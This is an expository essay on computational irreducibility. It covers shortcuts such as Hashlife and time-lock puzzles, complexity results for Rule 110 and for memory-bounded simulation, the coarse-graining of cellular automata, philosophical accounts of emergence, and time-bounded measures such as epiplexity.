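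Growth rates alone do not determine which method is faster at a fixed horizon, so constant factors can matter a great deal to a bounded predictor. If a forecast of tomorrow's weather takes a week instead of an hour, it arrives too late to be useful. Tabatabaei Ghomi gives an example in which bacteria double in every generation. A program that adds the new bacteria one at a time needs 2ⁿ − 1 additions for n generations, while a program that doubles the total needs only n operations. Tabatabaei Ghomi also considers a clumsier doubling program that performs more operations, though its work still grows in proportion to n. The program that adds bacteria one at a time is faster than this one until n reaches 10.

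The theorems also don't rule out stored answers, such as Wolfram's file of the first million cells of Rule 30's centre column. Any program can be given a table of answers for finitely many inputs, which it can then look up almost immediately. The growth rate of its running time stays the same, because infinitely many inputs are not in the table.

A program can also build such a table while it runs. In 1984 Bill Gosper published a method for the Game of Life, now known as Hashlife, that stores how each square block of cells develops and reuses the result whenever the same block appears again. The method is easier to follow on a single row of cells. Under any elementary rule, a block of four cells determines its two middle cells one step later. For a block of eight, the program looks up cells 1–4, 3–6 and 5–8, which gives cells 2–7 after one step. It then looks up cells 2–5 and 4–7 of the new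 row, which gives cells 3–6 after two steps. For Rule 30, the block 00010000 gives 1001. The program stores this result and can use it to find the middle of a block of sixteen four steps later.

Doubling the size of a stored block doubles the number of steps Hashlife can advance in one lookup. With a block of 2²⁰ cells, about a million, it advances 262,144 steps. If the pattern is repetitive, only a few different blocks of each size occur, so the table of stored blocks stays small. This lets Hashlife simulate trillions of steps of some Game of Life patterns in seconds. In a disordered pattern, large blocks rarely recur, so the program spends its time filling a table it seldom uses and can be slower than plain simulation. The user doesn't need to know a pattern's regularities in advance, but the pattern must have some for Hashlife to be faster.

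### Many processors and the P-completeness of Rule 110

Parallel hardware can run a simulation in less time, but it doesn't reduce the number of operations. With one processor per cell, a computer can update a whole row of Rule 30 at once and reach step n in n rounds, though it still performs about n² updates. It is harder to determine whether many processors could reach step n in far fewer than n rounds.

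Processors working in parallel can predict Rule 90 in far fewer rounds than it has steps. The formula based on Pascal's triangle gives the cell at step one million as the XOR of 128 cells of the starting row. The processors can XOR these in pairs, then XOR the 64 results in pairs, and so on, which takes seven rounds. For step n, the number of rounds is at most about log n.

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length n, such as n² or n³. NC is the class of yes-or-no problems that a parallel computer with a polynomial number of processors can solve in a number of parallel steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of log n. Every problem in NC is also in P, because a single processor can do the work of all the processors in turn and still finish in polynomial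 time. Most researchers believe that some problems in P are not in NC, but no one has proved it.

A problem is P-complete if it is in P and every other problem in P can be translated into it by a computation that uses very little memory, and hence few parallel rounds. If any P-complete problem is in NC, then all of P is. In 2006 Neary and Woods proved that predicting Rule 110 is P-complete. Their problem is to find the colour of a given cell t steps after a given starting row, where t is written as a string of t marks, so the input is at least t symbols long.

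Matthew Cook proved that Rule 110 is universal, but his construction relied on an older way of turning Turing machines into tag systems, which could make a computation exponentially longer. A problem that takes a Turing machine n² steps might have needed something like 2ⁿ steps of Rule 110, and a fast way to predict the automaton would then have been little help with the original problem. Neary and Woods found a translation that lengthens the computation only polynomially.

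If P differs from NC, no parallel method can predict Rule 110 from every starting row in, say, log² n or log³ n rounds. The theorem does not rule out a method that takes √n rounds, which would need 1,000 rounds instead of a million to predict a million steps. It also does not rule out a way for one processor to find the answer in fewer operations than simulation takes, or a faster method for a particular starting row. It is still the best evidence that some simple automata have no shortcut as large as the one for Rule 90.

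Tabatabaei Ghomi also discusses other writers' suggestion that a process be treated as irreducible if predicting it is NP-hard. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. This standard does not suit a fully specified system like Rule 110. Simulating n steps takes polynomial time in n, so when n counts towards the length of the input, prediction is in P and can be NP-hard only if P equals NP. Whether P equals NP was still an open question when Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* appeared in November 2026.

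Results that depend on unproved assumptions call for caution, because a widely used assumption that rules out shortcuts was recently refuted. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. The exponential-time hypothesis held that every method for solving it takes at least 2ᶜⁿ steps for some constant c above zero, and researchers had derived many other lower bounds from it. In October 2026 OpenAI proved the hypothesis false. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that the new algorithm's running time has an exponent that grows like n log log n/√(log n) instead of in proportion to n. The refutation does not settle whether P equals NC.

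It also shows that a growth rate may imply little about a problem of realistic size. If the hidden constant in the new exponent were 1, the exponent for a million variables would fall from 1,000,000 to about 967,000. Lance Fortnow, who writes the blog with William Gasarch, predicts that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the method that practical 3-SAT programs use.

### Predicting with less memory

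The best-known recent advance concerns how much memory a computation needs. In *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space*, Williams (2025) proved that if a Turing machine with several tapes runs for t steps, another machine can find the same answer using about √(t log t) squares of tape. John Hopcroft, Wolfgang Paul and Leslie Valiant set the previous record, t/log t, in 1975. For a trillion steps, ignoring constant factors, the old bound is about 25 billion squares and the new one about 6.3 million.

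Williams divides the run into blocks of b steps. A tape head can move at most b squares during a block, so the block's result depends only on a few stretches of tape, whose contents were left by a few earlier blocks. To find the result of the last block, one can recompute the blocks it depends on, then the blocks those depend on, and so on back to the start. These dependencies form a tree up to t/b levels high. The obvious way to work through the tree keeps about b symbols in memory for every level, or t in total, so it saves no memory over running the program directly.

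James Cook and Ian Mertz had found a way to use the same memory at every level, even while it holds other data. A small example with numbers gives the idea. Suppose that two registers hold 5 and 3, which another part of the computation will need later. We can add x to the first and y to the second, and subtract them again afterwards, but we have no spare registers for x and y. We want to add their product to a third register. If x = 2 and y = 4, we can add and subtract four products in turn:

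(5 + 2)(3 + 4) − (5 + 2)·3 − 5·(3 + 4) + 5·3 = 49 − 21 − 35 + 15 = 8.

The third register has now gained 2 × 4, and the first two can go back to 5 and 3. With a more elaborate version of this trick, evaluating the whole tree takes about b + (t/b) log b memory. The two terms balance when b is about √(t log t), which gives Williams's bound.

The method saves memory but takes much more time. Each time it adds or subtracts x, it has to recompute x from the level below, which involves repeated computations at the level below that. Henzinger, Pyne and Ragavan (2026), in *Catalytic Tree Evaluation from Matching Vectors*, put the running time at 2 to the power of a constant times √(t log t). For a trillion steps and a constant of 1, that number has about 1.9 million digits. Williams's theorem shows that a predictor can find the result of t steps using far fewer than t squares of memory, which many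 researchers had thought impossible. It does not show that a predictor can do so with less computation.

The theorem also leads to a lower bound on the time needed to predict whether a given program, on a given input, will halt without using more than k squares of memory. This problem is always decidable, because a program with limited memory has only finitely many states, and once it returns to an earlier state it repeats forever. But it may pass through exponentially many states first, so simulation can take exponential time. Williams proved that no multitape machine can solve the problem in n¹·⁹⁹ steps, or in n to any other fixed power below 2. Most complexity theorists expect that the time required grows faster than any fixed power of n. Proving this would show that P differs from PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Williams notes that simulating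 t steps in tᵋ memory, for every ε above zero, would be enough to separate the two classes.

Later results have extended the theorem to other machines. Williams's original method relies on a tape head moving only one square at a time, so it does not cover ordinary computers, which can jump to any memory address. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) includes a proof that t steps of a single-tape machine need only about t^(2/5) memory, improving on the record of √t that had stood since 1968. A single-tape machine can imitate t steps of a random-access computer in about t² steps, so, as Henzinger and colleagues point out, those t steps need only about t^(4/5) memory. Williams announced further extensions with Danil Sibgatullin in an abstract for a 2026 talk, *Some Recent Developments in Space Complexity*.

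Machines that toss coins are harder to simulate in little memory, because a method that recomputes part of a run must use the same tosses each time. Ben Daniel's *Randomized, Quantum and Postselected Multitape Time in Deterministic Space t/sqrt(log t)* (2026) reduces the memory needed to simulate t steps of such machines, and of quantum ones, to about t/√(log t). For a trillion steps, this cuts memory by a factor of about six. None of these results makes prediction faster than simulation.

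### A shortcut hidden in the specification

Sometimes a fast method exists, but only some people can use it. For example, a program might start with 2 and square it ten times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by 77. The results are 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. The system is fully specified, but someone who knows only the rule and the starting value would naturally carry out all ten squarings.

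Anyone who knows that 77 = 7 × 11 can find the answer faster. Ten squarings turn 2 into 2 to the power 2¹⁰, or 2¹⁰²⁴. Of the positive numbers below 77, (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60 share no prime factor with it, so Euler's theorem implies that 2⁶⁰ leaves remainder 1 when divided by 77. Multiplying by 2⁶⁰ therefore doesn't change the remainder, and we can replace the exponent with its remainder on division by 60. Since 1024 = 17 × 60 + 4, the answer is 2⁴ = 16.

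In this small example, we could also have noticed that the values repeat every four steps. If the divisor is the product of two secret primes with hundreds of digits each, the values normally take far too long to repeat for anyone to notice. Someone who knows the primes can still find the result of a trillion squarings with a few thousand multiplications. Everyone else knows the same rule and starting value. The rule includes the divisor, which determines the primes because a number has only one prime factorisation, but finding them may take more computation than performing all the squarings.

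In 1996 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner used this difference to design time-lock puzzles, encrypted messages meant to stay unreadable until a set time has passed. The sender chooses two large primes, uses them to compute the result of a long chain of squarings quickly, and hides the message's key with that result. The recipient gets the product of the primes but not the primes themselves, and so has to work through the chain. Extra processors help little, since each squaring needs the result of the one before.

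Rivest published a puzzle of this kind in 1999. It required about 80 trillion squarings, and he expected it to take 35 years, allowing for improvements in hardware. Bernard Fabrot solved it in 2019 after running an ordinary desktop computer for about three and a half years. He found no mathematical shortcut and had to do all the squarings, as Rivest had expected, but Rivest had misjudged how fast future computers would be.

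The security of these puzzles is also unproven. No one has proved that factoring is hard for ordinary computers, and a large enough quantum computer could factor the number with Peter Shor's 1994 algorithm. In 2020 Lior Rotem and Gil Segev proved a partial result about methods that use only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo the published number. Any such method that substantially shortened the chain of squarings would also reveal the factors. A method that used the digits of the numbers in some other way might shorten the chain without revealing them.

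The sequence of remainders, like the powers of 3 in base 6, has a shortcut that someone who knows only the rule could miss for years, but in this case the sender has hidden it on purpose.

### Why theorems about large chessboards do not settle ordinary chess

In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein studied chess generalised to an n × n board, with more pieces on larger boards. They proved that deciding whether White can force a win from a given position is EXPTIME-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems solvable in exponential time. The time hierarchy theorem implies that some problems solvable in exponential time have no polynomial-time solution, so the hardest ones, including generalised chess, have none. This result does not depend on P differing from NC or on any other unproved assumption.

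The theorem describes how the work of solving n × n chess grows as n increases, so it implies nothing strict about the 8 × 8 board. Ordinary chess has one fixed n and a finite number of positions, which John Tromp has estimated at about 5 × 10⁴⁴. In principle, a table could list the correct result for every position, as endgame tables already do for positions with few pieces. Solving ordinary chess therefore takes O(1) time, because a constant bounds the number of steps. That constant may be hopelessly large, but the theorem gives no information about its size. The proof also encodes computations in arrangements of pieces too large to fit on a normal board.

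The result also depends on the rules. Fraenkel and Lichtenstein left out the rule that allows a player to claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or pawn move. If a similar rule keeps the length of every game below some fixed power of n, a computer can solve the problem with polynomial memory by trying one line of play at a time. The problem is then in PSPACE. Nobody has shown that P differs from PSPACE, so the proof that the problem has no fast solution no longer works.

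Finally, the theorem concerns perfect play, which is a different problem from predicting a chess engine. Stockfish stops searching whether or not it has found the best move, and repeating its search takes only seconds or minutes on a normal computer. Even if perfect play on the ordinary board were proved infeasible to compute, there could still be a faster way to predict Stockfish's next move than running Stockfish.

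## Predicting less than the exact state

Physicists rarely try to predict exact states. A room contains too many air molecules for any computer to follow, yet a simple equation relates the air's pressure, volume and temperature. In 2004, the physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld pointed out in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* that Wolfram's thesis is a problem for physics only if predictions must be perfectly precise, and that coarser information is usually enough. They tested this on the 256 elementary cellular automata using coarse-graining, which merges many detailed states into one.

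### Merging cells into blocks

Their method divides the row into blocks of N cells and replaces each block with one new cell. A projection P determines the colour of the new cell from the pattern in the block. Time becomes coarser too, because one step of the new automaton stands for N steps of the old one. For every starting row, the two automata must satisfy

P(row after N steps of the old rule) = one step of the new rule applied to P(row).

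Running the old automaton and then merging cells must therefore give the same result as merging cells and then running the new automaton. If this holds for one step of the new automaton, it holds for any number of steps. Someone who only wants the coarse row can then merge the cells at the start and run only the new automaton.

Rule 128 is a small example. Under this rule a cell becomes black only if it and both its neighbours are black. We can replace each pair of cells with one new cell, which is black only if both cells in the pair are black. A pair's state after two steps depends on six cells, the pair itself and the pairs on either side. Its left cell ends up black only if the first five start black, and its right cell only if the last five do. Both end up black exactly when all six start black, which means that all three new cells start black. The new automaton therefore also follows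 Rule 128.

Other projections fail, such as the one that makes the new cell black if at least one cell in the pair is black. It turns both 11 11 11 and 10 10 10 into three black cells. But after two steps of Rule 128, the middle pair is 11 in the first case and 00 in the second, so no rule for the new automaton can be right in both cases.

In a longer 2006 paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, the same two physicists coarse-grained Rule 184, a simple model of one-lane traffic. A black cell is a car, which moves one place to the right if the cell ahead is empty. They replaced each pair of cells with the number of cars in it, which gave an automaton with three colours. Over two steps, one car passes from a pair to the next if the first pair has at least one car and the next has at most one, and otherwise none does. For example,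 the row 11 01 00 00 becomes 2 1 0 0, and the rule turns this into 1 1 1 0. Simulating the cars for two steps gives 01 01 01 00, which has the same counts. The coarse forecast leaves out the cars' exact positions but still shows where the road is empty, flowing or jammed.

The new automaton has 1/N as many cells and takes 1/N as many steps, so simulating it takes about 1/N² as many updates. Grouping cells in pairs therefore cuts the work to about a quarter, no matter how far ahead the forecast goes. Saving more than a fixed factor requires a new automaton that can itself be predicted without simulating every step, or one that can be coarse-grained repeatedly.

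### Which rules they could coarse-grain

Israeli and Goldenfeld coarse-grained 240 of the 256 elementary rules. The 16 they could not coarse-grain were Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, and the versions of these rules that swap left and right, black and white, or both. Rule 154 produces fairly regular patterns, so failure to coarse-grain a rule is not a reliable sign of complicated behaviour. Israeli and Goldenfeld did not know whether they failed for some fundamental reason or because they ran out of computing power.

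The number of projections to search grows very quickly with block size. A block of N cells has 2 to the power N possible patterns, and a projection can make each of them black or white, which gives 65,536 projections for blocks of four and about 3.4 × 10³⁸ for blocks of seven. In *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, Song and Grochow (2020) avoid checking them all. Their program chooses colours for the patterns one at a time and abandons a partial projection as soon as it leads to a contradiction. On a laptop, it searched for every coarse-graining of one elementary rule by another with blocks of up to seven cells. It found 56 new ones but none for the 16 rules, and Song and Grochow still listed it as an open question whether those rules can be coarse-grained at all.

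Israeli and Goldenfeld suspected, but did not prove, that almost every automaton can be coarse-grained if the blocks are large enough. A table that lists what happens to every combination of three large blocks is very long, but a short program can compute it from the original rule. The table is therefore very regular, and a projection might exploit that regularity. In their experiments, automata with more regular tables were easier to coarse-grain. Magiera and Dzwinel (2014), in *A Novel Algorithm for Coarse-Graining of Cellular Automata*, found that the proportion of elementary rules with a coarse version rises strongly with block size.

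### How much a coarse forecast still says

The result for Rule 110 is the most striking, because Rule 110 is universal. Under this rule, the pattern 01010 can appear only in the starting row. Israeli and Goldenfeld replaced each block of five cells with a single cell, black for 01010 and white for the other 31 patterns. The new automaton follows Rule 0, which turns everything white in one step. Its future is completely predictable, but the prediction is only that 01010 will not appear after the starting row. This prediction is the same for every starting row, so it reveals nothing about what Rule 110 is computing. Israeli and Goldenfeld themselves qualify such predictable aspects of the rule with the words "however trivial".

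They also coarse-grained Rule 110 in a way that preserves far more. Some patterns differ only in details that don't affect what happens later, so they can be merged. With blocks of twelve cells, this eliminates 1,131 of the 4,096 patterns. But the resulting automaton still reproduces all the long-run behaviour of Rule 110, so it is just as hard to predict.

The number of successful coarse-grainings is therefore a poor measure of how much anyone can usefully predict. Of the 56 that Song and Grochow added, 32 lead to Rule 0 or its all-black counterpart, Rule 255. Another 12 lead to Rule 204, under which every cell keeps its colour for ever. These are just as easy to use but more informative, because the forecast depends on the starting row. One of the 12 is a coarse-graining of Rule 232, under which each cell takes the majority colour among itself and its two neighbours. Someone who knows the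 projection can work out Rule 232's coarse state at step one million directly from the starting row.

Rule 146 is an intermediate case. Its patterns look random, and the effects of a small change to the starting row can spread without limit. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped its cells into blocks of three, replaced each block with one cell that was black only if all three were black, and obtained Rule 128. Under Rule 128, a cell is black after t steps exactly when it and the t cells on each side of it were black at the start, so one can predict when any large black region will disappear. But a random starting row has few such regions. For a block to be solid black after nine steps of Rule 146, 21 neighbouring cells must all start black, which has a chance of about one in two million. Always forecasting "not solid black" would therefore almost never be wrong, even with no knowledge of the starting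 row.

Rule 30 cannot be coarse-grained to Rule 0, whatever the block size, because every pattern can occur at every step. We can find a row that produces a given pattern by choosing the row's two rightmost cells freely and working leftwards. Rule 30 XORs the left-hand cell with a function of the other two, so each remaining cell has only one possible colour. Every pattern therefore has exactly four predecessors, one for each choice of the two rightmost cells.

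In Rule 30, all patterns of a given length have the same number of predecessors, so a random starting row leads to an equally random row at every later step. Among any million neighbouring cells, the number of black ones will almost certainly be within 2,000 of 500,000. This forecast requires no simulation, but it doesn't predict the colour of any particular cell or apply to the pattern that grows from a single black cell.

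Sornette (2025) is much more optimistic in *Mastering Uncertainty*. He cites Israeli and Goldenfeld and the gas law to argue that irreducibility "is not absolute" but reflects a failure to identify the relevant variables. The gas law is a good example of a coarse description that is both simple and informative. The Rule 110 result does not show that every system has such a description, because a variable that is always white carries no information about the system's state.

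### Prediction as a matter of degree

Tabatabaei Ghomi argues that irreducibility, however one defines it, rules out prediction only by an extreme standard. A definition based on the halting theorem excludes only a method that works in all cases. One based on growth rates guarantees that no method is faster than simulation only as time increases without limit. One based on the difficulty of finding an exact answer leaves room for approximate answers. For example, seating wedding guests so that friends share a table and enemies do not is NP-hard, but computers can find acceptable plans quickly. Scientists never predict everything, for all time, with perfect precision, so a system could be irreducible and still predictable enough for any practical purpose. Tabatabaei Ghomi does not claim, however, that a useful coarse description always exists.

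Weather forecasters already treat success as a matter of degree. One of their measures is the Brier score,

B = (1/n) Σᵢ Σⱼ (pᵢⱼ − Eᵢⱼ)²,

where n is the number of forecasts, pᵢⱼ is the probability that forecast i gave to outcome j, and Eᵢⱼ is 1 if that outcome happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Tabatabaei Ghomi imagines ten days on which it always rains. A forecaster who is certain of rain every day scores 0, and one who is certain of sunshine every day scores 2.

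Two other forecasters each predict rain on six of the days and sunshine on four, and each is right six times out of ten. The cautious one is always 60% confident. She adds 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32 to her total when she is right and 0.6² + 0.6² = 0.72 when she is wrong, for an average of 0.48. The overconfident one makes the same predictions with 90% confidence. She adds only 0.02 when she is right but 1.62 when she is wrong, for an average of 0.66. Someone who said "50%" every day would score 0.5, so the cautious forecaster does barely better than this and the overconfident one does worse.

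A forecast can score perfectly on a question that wasn't worth asking. For example, anyone who forecasts white for every later cell in the Rule 0 version of Rule 110 will always get a perfect score of 0. To judge how useful a forecast is, we also have to compare it with one made without knowing the starting state.

Tabatabaei Ghomi's argument works best for physical systems, which nobody can measure perfectly. In a cellular automaton, perfect precision is an ordinary standard that some forecasts meet. The formula for Rule 90 gives the exact colour of any cell at step one million, though nobody has found a comparable method for Rule 30. Asking for less precision doesn't always help either. The colour of one cell is a single bit, so the only less precise answer is a probability, yet Neary and Woods proved that predicting that colour is P-complete for Rule 110. Tabatabaei Ghomi also claims that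 irreducibility disappears in a coarse-grained view, but the cited projection onto Rule 0 shows only that one such view is predictable.

### Emergence as what only simulation can derive

His main target is a philosophical theory of emergence. Philosophers call a feature of a whole system emergent if it seems new or unexpected given everything known about the parts. Some believe such features are something more than the parts, while others think they only seem surprising because people do not yet understand the parts well enough. Mark Bedau proposed a position in between. He calls a large-scale feature weakly emergent if it follows from the system's starting state and the rules for its parts, but can be derived from them only by simulation. Bedau illustrates the idea with cellular automata in *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*.

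Tabatabaei Ghomi compares a pendulum with a pinball machine. The formula x(t) = A cos(ωt) gives the position of an ideal pendulum at any time t, where A is the amplitude and ω is the angular frequency. There seems to be no such formula for the ball in a pinball machine, so one has to follow it from bounce to bounce. But before trigonometry was invented, the pendulum would have seemed to lack a formula too. Bedau appeals to computational irreducibility to explain why no one will ever find a formula for pinball. If the process has no shortcut, the ball's position is emergent for every possible observer.

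Philippe Huneman added a second condition, that an interesting emergent feature must show stable regularities at the larger scale. On his account, the small-scale process is irreducible, but something like coarse-graining makes the large-scale behaviour predictable. This fits many familiar examples, such as a traffic jam that keeps its shape while cars join and leave it.

Tabatabaei Ghomi argues that both philosophers face a dilemma. If they require predictions to be complete and exact, irreducibility may guarantee that nobody can make them without simulation. But nobody can predict any real physical system that way, so everything in nature would count as emergent, including the pendulum. If they accept less exact predictions, they can separate the pendulum from the pinball machine, but irreducibility no longer guarantees that the ball is unpredictable. Huneman could instead define emergent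 features as those that coarse-graining makes predictable, but he would then have to say how much coarse-graining is allowed, which irreducibility does not determine.

Bedau's best reply is to restrict his claim to fully specified systems and state exactly which question he means. Measurement error makes every pendulum imperfectly predictable, but it doesn't affect predictions of a cellular automaton. Requiring an exact answer does distinguish some automata from others, since Rule 90 has a shortcut and Rule 30 may not. He can also apply his definition directly to a coarse feature, and call it emergent if no method finds that feature much faster than simulation. This avoids the dilemma, but someone then has to prove irreducibility separately for each feature, and nobody has proved it even for single cells of Rule 30.

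Zwirn defends an objective notion of emergence in a similar way. He separates the irreducibility of a process, which does not depend on any observer, from the surprise people feel at its result. A being that could run thousands of steps in its head might not be surprised by Langton's ant, but the process would be just as irreducible. His definition of irreducibility allows approximations only if the exact state can be recovered from them quickly, so it doesn't cover a coarse forecast that permanently discards information. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* responds to a related objection, which it attributes to Jessica Wilson among others, that Bedau's definition concerns only what people can know. The paper keeps Bedau's condition but also requires that the large-scale states have a compressed description.

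Since prediction comes in degrees, perhaps emergence does too. Bedau suggested this himself, and Paul Hovda tried to measure how emergent a feature is by how much simulation it takes to derive it. That amount, however, depends on the formal language used to describe the system and on what counts as a step. Finding Rule 90's row at time one million takes about a trillion steps if a step is one cell update, but seven if the language includes the jumps of 2ᵏ rows as basic operations. Hovda acknowledged that the amount of simulation might be relative to a system of derivation. Tabatabaei Ghomi concludes that the measure would partly reflect an arbitrary choice and could not be used to compare emergence across sciences that use different formal languages.

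That conclusion is somewhat too strong for computation. Ordinary models of computation can simulate one another with only a polynomial increase in time, so the difference between polynomial and exponential work doesn't depend on which model Hovda chooses. His exact numbers do depend on the model, and so do comparisons between features that need similar amounts of work. Instead of counting steps, *An Algorithmic Approach to Emergence* (2022) looks for points at which allowing a more complex model shortens the total description of the data. This ignores how long the model takes to run, which is what matters most to a bounded predictor, and the paper leaves an extension to limited computation for later work.

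### Coarse questions can be hard too

Less detailed questions are not always easier to answer. Suppose a program computes for a trillion steps, then turns the whole screen black if its answer is yes and white if its answer is no. Merging the pixels into one gives the coarsest possible picture of the screen, but predicting its colour is exactly as hard as predicting the program's answer.

Merging cells can even reveal hidden complexity. The three simple rules that Noronha combined reproduce Rule 110 only when the cells are read in blocks of three. In Israeli and Goldenfeld's experiments, by contrast, the coarse rule was never more complex than the original. The two results are compatible because Noronha applied different rules to neighbouring cells, while Israeli and Goldenfeld applied one rule to all of them. Noronha's match with Rule 110 is exact from the first step if every block starts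 in one of two particular patterns. In simulations, more than 90% of random starting rows also settled into the same behaviour.

The Game of Life provides a less artificial example. From a random start on a large grid, the proportion of living cells settles at about 3%. It is natural to try to derive this number from the rules. Suppose that each cell is alive with probability p, independently of the others. Each cell has eight neighbours, so the rules for birth and survival make the proportion alive at the next step

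28p³(1 − p)⁵(3 − p).

This equation has a stable solution at p ≈ 0.37, more than ten times too high. The assumption of independence fails because most long-surviving cells belong to small stable shapes, such as four-cell squares, surrounded by empty space.

Thomas Schmickl examined this problem in *Strong Emergence Arising from Weak Emergence* (2022). He found that simple equations for the population predict it well once they are fitted to simulation data. A model he built from the rules for single cells failed, as did one at an intermediate scale. He suggests that the long-run density may therefore be strongly emergent, meaning that it does not reduce to the rules. That doesn't follow, because the simulations that produce the density use only those rules and a starting pattern. The failure of two models also doesn't rule out a better one. But the example shows that obvious shortcuts can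 fail even when the answer is a single number, and that finding a formula that works may require many simulations.

Whether a system is irreducible depends on the question, and there is no general procedure for finding the easy questions. Even for elementary automata, where the possible projections of a block can be listed, Song and Grochow saw no pattern in which ones work. To find a coarse-graining of Rule 29 with blocks of seven cells, one version of their program made about 1.35 million comparisons and another made 241,000. A search that happened to begin with the pattern 1010101 took only 60 comparisons. They had no general way to prove that no coarse-graining exists between two given rules, so when a search fails at one block size, a larger block might still succeed.

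## Why compression still matters to a predictor with limited computing power

It is not obvious what a coarse-grained rule can add for someone who already knows a system's exact rule and starting state. The Kolmogorov complexity of a pattern is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A short program can compute any row of the Rule 30 pattern from the row's number, so perhaps a few hundred bits are enough to describe the row of two million cells at step one million. Finding another pattern in the row can shorten that description by at most those few hundred bits. By this measure, traffic jams, gliders (small shapes that travel across the Game of Life) and goals are all redundant once the system is fully specified.

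But Kolmogorov complexity does not account for running time. A predictor that can perform only a billion of the trillion or so cell updates in the simulation cannot use the short description to get the answer, even though it has that description. A longer description that gives even part of the answer in time would be more useful to it.

### Two-part descriptions with a time limit

Statisticians already had a way to decide whether a pattern is worth the bits it takes to state. The minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced, chooses the model H that minimises

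L(H) + log 1/P(x | H),

where L(H) is the number of bits needed to state the model and P(x | H) is the probability that the model gives to the data x. Logarithms are to base 2, so data with probability 1/8 take three bits. Suppose that 1,000 tosses of a bent coin give 900 heads. If the model is a fair coin, the tosses take 1,000 bits. If the model gives heads a probability of 0.9, they take about 469, and ten bits are enough to state that probability, for a total of about 479. A model that listed every toss would leave nothing more to describe, but the list itself would take 1,000 bits.

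This principle has no time limit, so the best model of Rule 30 is still the simulator. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) add a limit in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*. They allow only programs P that can, within T steps, both calculate the probability of any given data and generate samples with those probabilities. Among these programs, they choose the one that minimises

|P| + E[log 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the program's length in bits, X is the data and E is an average over the data that might occur. They call the length of the winning program the epiplexity of X (short for "epistemic complexity"), and the second term its time-bounded entropy. Epiplexity measures the structure that a predictor can use within the time limit, and time-bounded entropy measures what still looks random to it. For a system with a known starting state, a conditional version supplies that state free of charge and counts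 only the bits needed to predict the result.

An invented example shows how the time limit matters. Suppose that a predictor has 1,000 starting rows of 64 cells and must describe what each row becomes after 48 steps, which is 64,000 cells in all. It can choose between three programs:

| Program | Length in bits | Bits for the data | Total | Operations per row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat each cell as a coin toss | 100 | 64,000 | 64,100 | 64 |
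| Follow familiar moving shapes | 5,000 | 30,000 | 35,000 | 500 |
| Simulate every step | 500 | 0 | 500 | 3,072 |

With 100 operations per row, the predictor can run only the first program, so the epiplexity is 100 bits. With 1,000 operations, the second program, the catalogue of shapes, gives the shortest total description, and the epiplexity rises to 5,000 bits. With 4,000 operations, the predictor can simulate the system, so it no longer needs the catalogue and the epiplexity falls to 500 bits. More time can never increase the total description length, because every program that was available before is still available, but it can raise or lower the epiplexity.

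Telling this predictor the rule would hardly help. Any program that uses the rule can include a copy of it, so being told an elementary rule can shorten the total description by only about eight bits plus a constant, ignoring the short time needed to read the copy. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies the measure to markets, notes that the epiplexity of simulated price paths can fall sharply once the learner receives the simulator's code. That can happen if the learner has time to run the code, but the predictor with 1,000 operations per row would still need its catalogue.

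### Random to anyone without the seed

The clearest theorem about time-bounded entropy concerns pseudorandom generators. A pseudorandom generator is a fast program G that stretches a short random seed of k bits into a longer string of n bits. By definition, no polynomial-time test can tell its outputs from truly random strings, except with a negligible advantage ε. For a polynomial-time observer who does not know the seed, Finzi and colleagues proved that, for some constant c,

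n − 2 − nε < time-bounded entropy ≤ n + c, and epiplexity ≤ c + nε.

For example, a generator might stretch a 256-bit seed into a million bits. An observer with unlimited time could describe any output in 256 bits by naming its seed. To a polynomial-time observer, the output contains almost a million bits of randomness and almost no structure.

The proof uses a good predictor as a test for telling the generator's outputs from random strings. Suppose that a fast program P gives some strings at least 2²⁰ times the probability they would have if all strings were equally likely. Probabilities add up to 1, so fewer than one string in a million can be given this much. If the generator's outputs were among these strings noticeably more often than random strings are, P would be a fast test for telling the two apart, and no such test exists. The same argument works for every other power of 2, and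 adding up the cases shows that P can save only about one bit on average, so the outputs take nearly n bits to describe. Treating every bit as a coin toss already achieves a total of n + c, so the best program can be only slightly longer than the one that does this.

The theorem assumes that pseudorandom generators exist, which nobody has proved, and a proof would imply that P differs from NP. It also concerns an observer who lacks the seed. Someone who knows the seed has a fully specified system that runs fast, and can predict every bit by running it. The theorem therefore shows that a short description can exist without being useful to a particular observer. It does not show that a fully specified system looks random to someone who knows its starting state. That can happen only if simulating the system takes more time than the person has.

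### Why Levin's complexity is not enough

An older measure, due to Leonid Levin, already takes time into account. It is the smallest value of

|p| + log t

over all programs p that produce a given string, where t is the number of steps that p takes. Finzi and colleagues object that this measure still treats pseudorandom strings as simple. A program can contain the 256-bit seed and run the generator. If that takes a billion steps, the logarithm adds only 30 bits, so the million-bit output has a Levin complexity of about 286 bits plus the length of the generator. The measure takes the best program for one particular string, and that program may contain a seed that the observer has no way to find.

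Even for a fully specified system, where the seed poses no difficulty, Levin's measure gives too little weight to running time, because doubling the number of steps adds only one bit. The trillion updates that produce the first million cells of Rule 30's centre column add about 40 bits. A predictor limited to a billion updates cannot use a program that needs a trillion, however short the program is.

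Levin's measure also gives a single number, which does not separate structure from noise. Moshe Koppel's sophistication separates them, but only for an observer with unlimited time. Finzi and colleagues show that simply adding a time limit to sophistication fails, because a short program that runs any other program and stops it when the time is up can then serve as the "structure" of every string. The data then contains everything specific to the string, so all strings have almost equally little structure by this measure.

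### What networks learned about Rules 15, 30 and 54

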